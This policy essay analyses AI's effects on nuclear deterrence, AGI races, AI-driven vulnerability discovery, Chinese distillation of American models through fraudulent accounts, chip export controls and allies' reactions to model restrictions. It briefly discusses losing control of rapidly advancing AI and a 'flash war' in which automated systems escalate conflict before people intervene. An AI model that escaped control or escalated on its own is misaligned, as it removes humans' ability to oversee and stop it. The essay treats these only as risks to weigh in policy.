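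Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months in an ocean that covers tens of millions of square miles. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to help find them. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an AI system that reliably located submarines could erode a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

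The United States got fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and 1980s, but never good enough to be sure of destroying all of them. A country that fears detection can use decoys, jam sensors or keep its submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect.

AI poses a more immediate threat to mobile launchers, the large trucks on which Russia and China carry some of their missiles. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than human analysts can read. AI is good at finding patterns in such data, so it could shrink the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But Russia and China can counter this cheaply by hiding launchers in tunnels, covering roads with netting, building dummies or moving the trucks more often, none of which requires advanced AI.

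An attacker would also have to find every weapon at the same time. Suppose a rival has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying everything is:

0.95^10 × 0.99^100 ≈ 0.22

The attack would fail almost four times in five, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If AI raised each of these chances to 99.9 percent, the attack would succeed about nine times in ten, but no president could test that figure before relying on it.

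Command networks are harder to assess because they rely heavily on secret software. AI could help an attacker break into them, but it could also help the owner find and repair weaknesses. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed. An attack on the network might therefore delay retaliation without preventing it.

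Missile defence has to track hundreds of objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, pick out the warheads from the decoys and hit them within half an hour. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Russia is also developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that would bypass missile defences.

An attack that destroyed most, but not all, of a rival's weapons could still matter. Many academics think losing even a few cities would be so terrible that no government would take the risk. American policy has long given more weight to limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that view is right, AI could give the leading country more bargaining power in a crisis without making a first strike safe.

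Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI could strengthen deterrence by making deception easier. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist expects AI to act as a "fog of war machine". In that case, a country hiding its weapons may gain as much from AI as a country looking for them.

### Could cheap weapons break deterrence?

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that nuclear forces have been safe mainly because attacking them costs too much. By the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce. The leading country could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More precise weapons with smaller warheads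 could also cut the deaths in a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken leaders' moral objections.

Pimpale gives the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, the country that builds missiles can always outspend the one that tries to stop them. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the defender.

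But that example requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would only bring it down to the price of the missile, and the rival could add cheap decoys.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult. Pimpale examines the accounts of two American rocket companies and finds that production makes up 31 to 51 percent of their spending. If AI eliminated all research and administrative costs, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold fall would also require cutting production costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale notes, however, that production includes a lot of office work, and that some satellite parts cost over $100,000 though their materials cost a few thousand.

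The argument also assumes that the rival's costs stay high while the leader builds. But a rival six months behind in AI would soon have cheap engineers too, and large satellite networks take years to launch, where everyone can see them. The scenario therefore needs a lead of years or one that keeps growing.

A very rapid advance in AI could give the leading country a decisive military advantage. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that such an advance could change their conclusion, because the outcome depends on whether that country turns AI progress into military power faster than its rival adapts. They worry most about better analysis of intelligence that a country already collects, because a better model for analysing existing satellite images would not warn the rival the way a new satellite network would. The country's leaders would still have to trust the model's analysis enough to start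 a nuclear war based on it.

### "Against racing to AGI" and its critics

Besides arguing that the leader may have to be far ahead, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a decisive advantage is less likely than supporters of a race assume. Military strength still depends largely on the number of important weapons a country has, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Spies can also steal the weights of the leader's best model. On a common five-level scale of security, AI companies reach only level two or three, but they would need level five to stop a determined attack by a powerful state.

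The best reply to these arguments is that AI may speed up AI research so much that a short lead becomes a huge one before spies, factories or rival laboratories can close it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country can use such an advantage only if it keeps control of its AI, and that very rapid development makes losing control more likely.

The risk of losing control of AI reduces the chance of a decisive advantage but doesn't rule it out. Suppose rapid AI research would give the leader a 50 percent chance of dominance if it kept control, and there is a 30 percent chance that it would lose control. The overall chance of dominance is then 35 percent, which is still very high for something so important. Better reasons for doubt are that weapons take time to build and that the rival's research would speed up too.

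Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe the choice to race as a game. They emphasise that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. After they allow for the dangers of racing and the lower chance of a decisive advantage, a country's payoffs are:

| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not race | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the best choice whatever the rival does. But in this table racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that when one country races, its rival becomes more likely to race too.

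Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did, and would race with probability p if it did not. Racing then gives the United States a payoff of 1, and restraint gives it an expected payoff of 3 × (1 − p), so restraint is better if p is below two-thirds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) states that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, which suggests that p is fairly low.

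### Does a fast race make war more likely?

In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about where the danger lies. Kreps thinks it comes from a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else's AI can do. She argues that rapid and visible progress could calm relations between the powers, partly because advanced AI could help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. Brundage thinks the problem is speed, because companies and governments neglect safety when they are afraid of losing. He also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene.

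Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so a slow approach would mean decades of uncertainty. Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

Kreps's argument also depends on governments being able to see one another's progress through published tests or estimates of computing power. A country that withholds its models gives its rivals less to observe, though it could still publish test results. If Kreps is right about uncertainty, keeping a model's abilities secret may be more dangerous than refusing to sell it.

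Fearon is less worried about war between great powers than about individuals and small groups who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Mueller stresses that governments act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could be as dangerous as a true one. He adds that China might be content to stay close behind the leader and then put AI to better use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

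RAND, which modelled decisive economic advantage, has also published work with a similar concern. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage endangers the United States because it drives an all-out race. They recommend making the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter new military uses of AI, regardless of who is first.

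### Cyber operations as a test

A new model can become a useful cyber weapon within weeks, without new factories. Cyber operations therefore offer the best current evidence on whether a lead in models gives a decisive advantage.

Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser shows how fast AI has improved at finding security flaws. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that its engineers fixed 22 flaws they found with Claude Opus 4.6, and then 271 they found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. VPNCentral's *Mozilla Fixed 423 Firefox Security Bugs in April* reports that Mozilla fixed a total of 423 in April 2026, including 41 that outsiders had reported.

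The jump from 22 to 271 is not a controlled comparison of the two models, since Mozilla may have searched more of the browser or spent more on the second attempt. It is still remarkable because only months earlier, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, open-source developers mostly knew AI bug reports as plausible-looking rubbish that wasted their time.

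*Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, an article in The Next Web, reports that Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mythos's contribution was speed. Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox, called the flaws "finite" and said defenders could at last find all of them. This may be too hopeful, because programmers keep adding new code, but attackers can no longer use a flaw once a defender has fixed it.

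Project Glasswing applied the same approach much more widely. In the project's first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that outside security firms checked a large sample of the flaws in open-source software and confirmed 90.6 percent of those they checked.

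Repairs came much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source developers, who had confirmed repairs to 97, or 6 percent, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic said that verifying, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. About five months into the project, Anthropic claimed 421 repairs in its public records, equal to about a quarter of the flaws it had reported by May. The security company VulnCheck could not reconcile that figure with the detailed entries in those records.

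In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic asks the public to trust data it will not release. Anthropic's own tests of weaker models in June give some support to his first point. But attackers also have to turn a flaw into a working attack, and Mythos Preview was a big advance in the British government's tests of hacking ability. The leading model may therefore be only slightly better than others at finding flaws but much better at exploiting them.

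Cyber operations easily pass the first two of the four steps. The third is much harder because the rival can repair its software, disconnect important systems and use AI to defend itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks have rarely had a severe, targeted effect even in wars involving the most capable states. Those wars took place before models like Mythos existed, so they are weak evidence about what such models could do.

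Fearon suggests that if both sides can penetrate each other's systems, each may become less confident that a complicated attack will work, which could make war slightly less likely. If only one side can, the access could greatly help its conventional forces for a while. The United States was about seven months ahead of the first comparable open-weight model, and there is no public sign that it gained a lasting hold over China in that time. Secret operations could have achieved more than the public knows, but even that would not show that the advantage was decisive.

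### Withhold the model, share it with defenders, or both?

The months before rivals get a similar model help defence only if the right people can use the existing one. A laboratory that let nobody use its model would waste that time. If it published the weights on the first day, attackers and defenders would get the model at the same time, and judging by the repair figures, many defenders would probably be too slow.

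The evidence therefore favours, for a limited time, keeping the most dangerous abilities off general sale and giving them to people who maintain important software. Glasswing roughly follows this approach. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would get access if they met its security requirements. The Cloud Security Alliance says the new members come from more than 15 countries.

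Nationality is a poor way to choose these defenders. American hospitals and banks depend on open-source software that people all over the world maintain, and a foreign developer who cannot use the best model may leave a flaw unfixed in software that an American network runs. When the Commerce Department restricted access by nationality in June, the resulting shutdown also left American defenders without Mythos 5 for two weeks.

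Sharing the flaws also conflicts with the aim of gaining an advantage over China. Once Mozilla repairs Firefox, Chinese users get the safer version too, and American intelligence agencies can no longer exploit the repaired flaws. A government that wanted the largest offensive advantage would keep the flaws secret, at the risk that China would find the same ones in American systems.

More time would help defenders only if they used it to fix flaws. In the first weeks of Glasswing, they found flaws much faster than they fixed them, so giving open-source projects money and engineers might have protected more systems than another month of secrecy. Glasswing is therefore much stronger evidence for a short delay for anyone who has not passed security checks, in China or elsewhere, than for a permanent ban on Chinese users.

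## Do restrictions keep a capability from a rival?

A restriction can stop a rival from using a particular model, but it usually only slows the rival's progress towards an equally good one. Rivals can learn from the leader in several ways, many of which do not involve using its models.

### How a capability reaches a rival

| Route | What the rival gets | What an access restriction can stop | What it cannot stop |
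|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use of the model while the provider allows it | Open use by the countries or companies it names | Use under a false identity, unless the provider notices |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, for good | Part of the flow of answers | Training on answers the rival already has, or on other models |
| Stolen weights | The whole model | Very little | Theft by spies or employees, which takes better security to prevent |
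| Open-weight releases | The whole model | Future releases by the country's own companies | Use of existing copies, or releases from other countries |
| Published research and moving staff | Methods, and the knowledge that they work | Nothing | Reading, hiring and imitation |
| Independent invention | An equivalent model | Nothing | The rival's own research |

Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and Chinese laboratories distilled it anyway, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A government ban would add legal penalties, but the company would still have to work out who its customers really are.

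Methods spread quickly even when outsiders can't study the model closely. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But ideas also flow back to the leader. American laboratories read Chinese papers and can study Chinese open models, and researchers often move to the companies with the most compute.

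*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an ability into its own model, other Chinese developers can distil it from that model. To keep the ability out of China, a restriction would therefore have to stop the most successful distiller, and slowing down the others would achieve little.

### How distillation works

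In distillation, a stronger model mostly supplies data for supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which a weaker model learns to imitate good solutions to problems. The stronger model can also remove bad examples from the training data or grade the weaker model's answers.

American companies also distill their competitors' models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

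The best public evidence on how well distillation works comes from DeepSeek, which used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows scores that Epoch AI collected.

| Model | Active parameters (billion) | AIME, competition mathematics (%) | MATH, easier mathematics (%) | GPQA, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, large | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
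| Distilled, small | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, very small | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model reached 95 percent of R1's score on MATH, the easier mathematics test, but only 69 percent of R1's score in science. The MATH results alone would greatly overstate how much of R1's capability the smaller model had acquired.

Copying also works less well for long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a model can approach another's benchmark scores through distillation without learning to recover from its own mistakes. A copied agent that chooses the right action 99 percent of the time but cannot recover from a wrong one would finish 90 percent of 10-step tasks but only 37 percent of 100-step tasks.

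Developers teach models to recover from mistakes through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes and failures. A model distilled from another model's outputs still has to make these attempts itself, which takes a lot of compute. Distillation can therefore give a laboratory a good starting point, but the laboratory still needs chips and skilled researchers to turn that into a frontier model.

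### The reported campaigns

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it told US senators about a larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba. Reuters reported that this campaign had produced more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

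The table converts these figures into tokens using Nathan Lambert's assumption that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Lambert trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude (million) | Rough number of tokens (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 1.5–4 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 | 34–85 |
| MiniMax | 13 | 130–325 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 | 288–720 |

For comparison, CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1. The three larger campaigns could therefore have supplied more than enough text for this stage of training, although not all of it would have been useful.

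These accusations come from a company that competes with the accused, and nobody outside it has verified the counts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from another American think tank, includes this warning beside its chart of the counts. But other companies have reported similar activity. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

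### What the US government has done about distillation

AP (2026) reported that on 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. His memo named no companies. He promised to share information with American developers, help them build defences and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. He also acknowledged that distilled models do not match all of the originals' abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

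The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security explains that the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would create a public list of them. Officials would then decide whether to add each company to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies. The president could also choose to freeze a company's assets. A separate bill from October would have the federal standards agency, NIST, write guidance on countering distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

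In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". By mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

Gaps in current law help explain why Congress is considering new legislation. Existing export controls do not cover distillation, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. Sokhansanj doubts that distillation is theft under current law, because a distiller receives the same kind of answers as any paying customer. Using false identities to get around a ban is easier to prosecute, so Sokhansanj wants the government to target fraudulent access and help companies share information about it, without giving them property rights in their models' answers.

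If AI companies shared information about distillation with each other, it would probably help more than another ban on Chinese users. Each company sees only the traffic on its own systems, and Just Security reports that companies share little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. The government could clarify the law without restricting any legitimate customer.

A commentary from Fudan University in China describes the accusations as the start of "a new round of technology controls", driven by American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

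### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said distillation is the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, "not merely a supplement". The agencies said it greatly shortens these companies' development times.

The agencies may have secret evidence, but some of what they published is inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 by distilling American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. Their list of those models includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025, so it could have used those two models only for later versions.

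The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The White House had made a similar accusation in July (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 because there was too little time.

The dates partly support Lambert. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, became unavailable on 12 June and returned on 1 July. Kimi K3 was already out when Bessent made his threat on 21 July, so Moonshot had access to Fable 5 for at most about 23 days before releasing it. Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so 23 days could be enough for some late fine-tuning, but it cannot explain most of Kimi K3's capabilities.

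CNAS makes a more careful case that distillation matters. It argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to spend so much effort on something useless, and notes that some Chinese researchers have complained that their industry relies on shortcuts. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, adds that Chinese research papers document a deliberate effort to distil the step-by-step reasoning of American models. This shows that Chinese researchers value distillation, but not how far behind they would be without it.

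DeepSeek's record is evidence against the view that distillation explains most of China's progress. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest recorded exchanges with Claude, yet it makes some of China's best models. It may have distilled other companies' models more heavily, or Anthropic may have missed some of its activity. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change DeepSeek made in reinforcement learning. He supports sanctions on laboratories that commit fraud, but expects that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress".

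Lambert is even more sceptical. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he accepts that the larger campaigns could meaningfully improve a model, but doubts that distillation is crucial or that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months. He has since argued that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's performance. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a laboratory that lost access to Claude might do nearly as well with an open model.

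Epoch AI has the most useful estimate, though it calls the evidence patchy. It guesses that distillation lets a laboratory match broad frontier abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers changed other things too, so distillation explains at most part of that saving.

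To measure the effect of distillation properly, researchers would have to train a Chinese frontier model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outsider has the data. The Chinese models of 2027 may provide a cheaper test. Anthropic introduced new safeguards against distillation in October, according to Zhou. If these work and distillation is as important as the security agencies believe, those models should fall further behind.

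### Are chip controls more effective?

Chip controls restrict something that takes a rival longer to reproduce than a model's abilities. A laboratory can collect millions of a model's answers in six weeks, and a new method can spread in months. A country that cannot buy advanced chips needs many years to build factories, develop the machines for them and learn to run them reliably. A distilled ability can also spread to every laboratory in China, while each chip can be in only one place at a time.

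There is good evidence that a shortage of chips holds Chinese laboratories back. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Executives who want access to more chips have a reason to exaggerate a shortage, but the spending figures also indicate one. Chinese laboratories have still stayed within months of the frontier, partly because they still get American chips.

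Anthropic notes that US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Until November, American controls covered selling chips but did not clearly cover renting them remotely.

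American policy also changed direction in January 2026, when the Commerce Department relaxed its export rules for certain advanced chips. It had presumed that it would refuse licences to export them to China, but BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The rule capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. A cap that high would let China buy a great deal of compute if officials approved the licences.

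In November the department tightened the rules on renting. BIS (2026), its export control bureau, said the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on physical chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main provisions, which took effect on 19 November:

- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
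- Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, these chips would take about five months to perform the 4 × 10^24 operations that Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. A model at the 10^26 threshold in China's draft export catalogue would take them more than ten years. If officials enforce the rule, it will allow small projects on rented American chips but not the training of future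 frontier models.

It is too early to see any effect. The 90 days run until February 2027, and the Commerce Department could still grant many licences. Exporters also have to find out who will use their chips, which is harder than checking where a shipment is going. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department expects "robust due diligence" of them.

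The same rule tightened US control of compute and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed the control on model weights, which was the only export category the United States had written for frontier models.

Putting chip restrictions ahead of efforts to stop distillation was probably the right order of priorities for anyone who wants to slow China down. Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation is almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect. The two policies do support each other, because distillation partly substitutes for compute, so a laboratory that loses either its rented chips or its ability to distil needs the other more.

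### Three earlier export controls

Governments have tried before to keep a technology from rivals. Three cases show how much the result depends on whether the technology is a machine, software or a product with many foreign suppliers.

**British textile machinery, 1774–1843.** Parliament banned the export of cotton and linen machinery in 1774 and of plans and models in 1781. It also barred skilled workers from emigrating to practise their trades. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered spinning mill at Cromford in 1771, and by 1784 a German merchant, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, had a copy running near Düsseldorf. Samuel Slater, who had trained with Arkwright's business partner, emigrated in 1789 and was spinning cotton in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

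Germany was 13 years behind Britain, and the United States was 19 years behind. The ban caused only part of that delay, since both countries also lacked experienced mechanics and the United States was at war until 1783. In 1824 Britain let its workers emigrate, and in 1843 it ended the ban on exporting machinery. By then, British machine makers had lost legal export sales for decades, and workshops in Belgium and elsewhere had learned to build the machines themselves.

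**American encryption, until 2000.** The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. In the early 1990s, companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one such key in eight days using idle time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

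American export controls on encryption hardly delayed a determined foreign government, because the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a strong encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. But ordinary foreigners who relied on American software went without strong encryption for several years, which probably made them easier to spy on. The United States dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000, but the weakened encryption made for export stayed in many products. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make modern browsers use it, including browsers in the United States.

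After American companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress put American commercial satellites under the same controls as weapons, starting in 1999. Because most Western satellites contained American parts, China lost nearly all its business launching satellites for foreign customers. That business began to recover in 2005, when China launched a satellite that the French company Alcatel had built without the controlled parts.

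The controls thus delayed one Chinese industry by about six years. They did not stop China's space programme, which put an astronaut into orbit in 2003. An American industry association estimated that satellite makers lost $21 billion in sales between 1999 and 2009. Congress allowed looser controls from 2013 but kept the ban on exports to China.

Chips resemble textile machinery because building them depends heavily on skilled people as well as plans. Model weights are closer to PGP because they can be copied at almost no cost, and one leak is enough to lose control of them. Hosted access has no good equivalent in these cases because the provider can stop serving a customer at any time. A hosted model is therefore easier to withhold than exported software, but only until the rival has its own model.

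### How many months does a restriction add?

The effect of a restriction is how much later a rival gets the capability than it would have without the restriction. Much of the lead over the rival would exist anyway, but officials often attribute all of it to the restriction.

A restriction can't keep a capability from a rival that already has it. In Anthropic's tests, a Chinese model could reproduce the hacking techniques that prompted the June ban on Fable 5, which suggests that China already had that capability.

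Claude Mythos Preview is a better case for withholding. Z.ai released a model as good at building exploits about five months later, by dates from the House Homeland Security Committee. Until then, Chinese hackers had no such model unless they had secret access. If Anthropic had sold hosted access to the general public, some of them could have tried to use Mythos Preview from the first day, although Anthropic's safeguards would have blocked part of what they wanted.

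But Z.ai might have needed almost five months even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone. Z.ai was already on the Entity List and could not buy Mythos Preview, which it eventually matched. According to the security agencies, it had instead distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and versions of Claude Opus by the middle of the year. So withholding one model does not stop distillation when its developer or other companies sell models that are nearly as good.

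A rough calculation suggests what cutting off all distillation might achieve. Suppose distillation saves Chinese laboratories two-thirds of the compute they would otherwise need, which is within Epoch AI's range. If research speed depends on compute as Gan assumes, losing distillation would slow their own research by 42 percent. In the earlier example with a diffusion rate of 0.10 and no feedback, the lead would then settle at 6.5 months instead of 4.

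Those 2.5 extra months are probably close to the most that a model restriction could add under these assumptions. The calculation assumes that the restriction stops all distillation and that Chinese laboratories have no other models to learn from. In practice, they could use open models, including each other's. According to Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, a complete cutoff would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories most, because large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

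Partial enforcement may also achieve much less than it seems to. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. If Anthropic had blocked 90 percent of that traffic, MiniMax would still have had 10 billion tokens, more than enough to distil R1. A provider has to block nearly all the useful answers to hinder a distiller that collects this many.

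The restriction would be worth more if access to American models greatly sped up AI research in China. Officials could check this before each release by testing what the best available Chinese model can already do and how much faster Chinese researchers would work with the new American one. CAISI routinely runs the first test, but nobody has published results from the second.

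## What does withholding models cost the country that does it?

How much withholding a model harms the country that does it depends mostly on how many people other than the rival lose access. The best evidence comes from the US directive of June 2026, which barred every foreign person from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, affecting allies, defenders, customers and Anthropic's own staff. Because the directive ended after 18 days, it is good evidence of the immediate harm but poor evidence of the larger harm that critics predict, such as allies changing suppliers over several years.

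### Allies' trust

On 14 June, two days after the directive, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" and fail to diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He also drew a parallel with the 2008 financial crisis (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*), when the links between banks spread one bank's losses to the rest. If thousands of organisations rely on the same few AI models, a single decision in Washington can disrupt all of them.

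Carney had other reasons to want alternatives. More than 70 percent of Canada's exports go to the United States, and he was already trying to double exports to other countries within a decade because of President Trump's trade war. A week before the directive, he had warned that foreign AI platforms could be used against Canadians (ABC News, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used*, 2026). Canada's programme committing billions to domestic computing capacity, described in *Canada cannot rent its AI future forever* (Sandle, 2026), dates from 2024, so the directive gave Canada another argument for a policy it already had.

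The timing is similar in Europe. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British security think tank, points to a European Commission package on "technological sovereignty" and to a group of companies, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Both were new in June, but governments and companies need months to prepare projects of this size. Hurel is probably right that the cut-off strengthened the case for them. Nobody appears to have published a figure for how much money moved because of the cut-off.

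Some of the strongest warnings also came from people with a commercial interest in the issue. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells governments and businesses an alternative to American AI. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, Gomez (2026) described the options as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom".

An ally can want a second supplier and still remain in an American-led group. Canada, for example, did not turn away from American AI companies. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at a G7 lunch on 17 June, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, and that Canada agreed. The lunch produced nothing binding.

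A short ban can have lasting effects because customers must plan for another one. Suppose a foreign hospital gains $10 million a year from the best American model and $9 million from a slightly weaker one that it runs on its own computers. If a sudden cut-off would cost it $20 million, it should choose the American model only if the chance of a cut-off is below 5 percent a year. Few customers would have put the chance that high before June. The hospital could reduce the damage by keeping the weaker model ready as a backup, which is close to what Carney recommended. The American company would then keep most of the business.

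Companies can reassure foreign customers only up to a point. Microsoft promised in 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Anthropic disagreed with the June directive but obeyed it the same day.

### Defenders' tools

The June shutdown left even vetted defenders without Mythos 5 for two weeks. Technology and security executives from the United States and abroad signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls and assess AI risks through an open, scientific process, according to RUSI.

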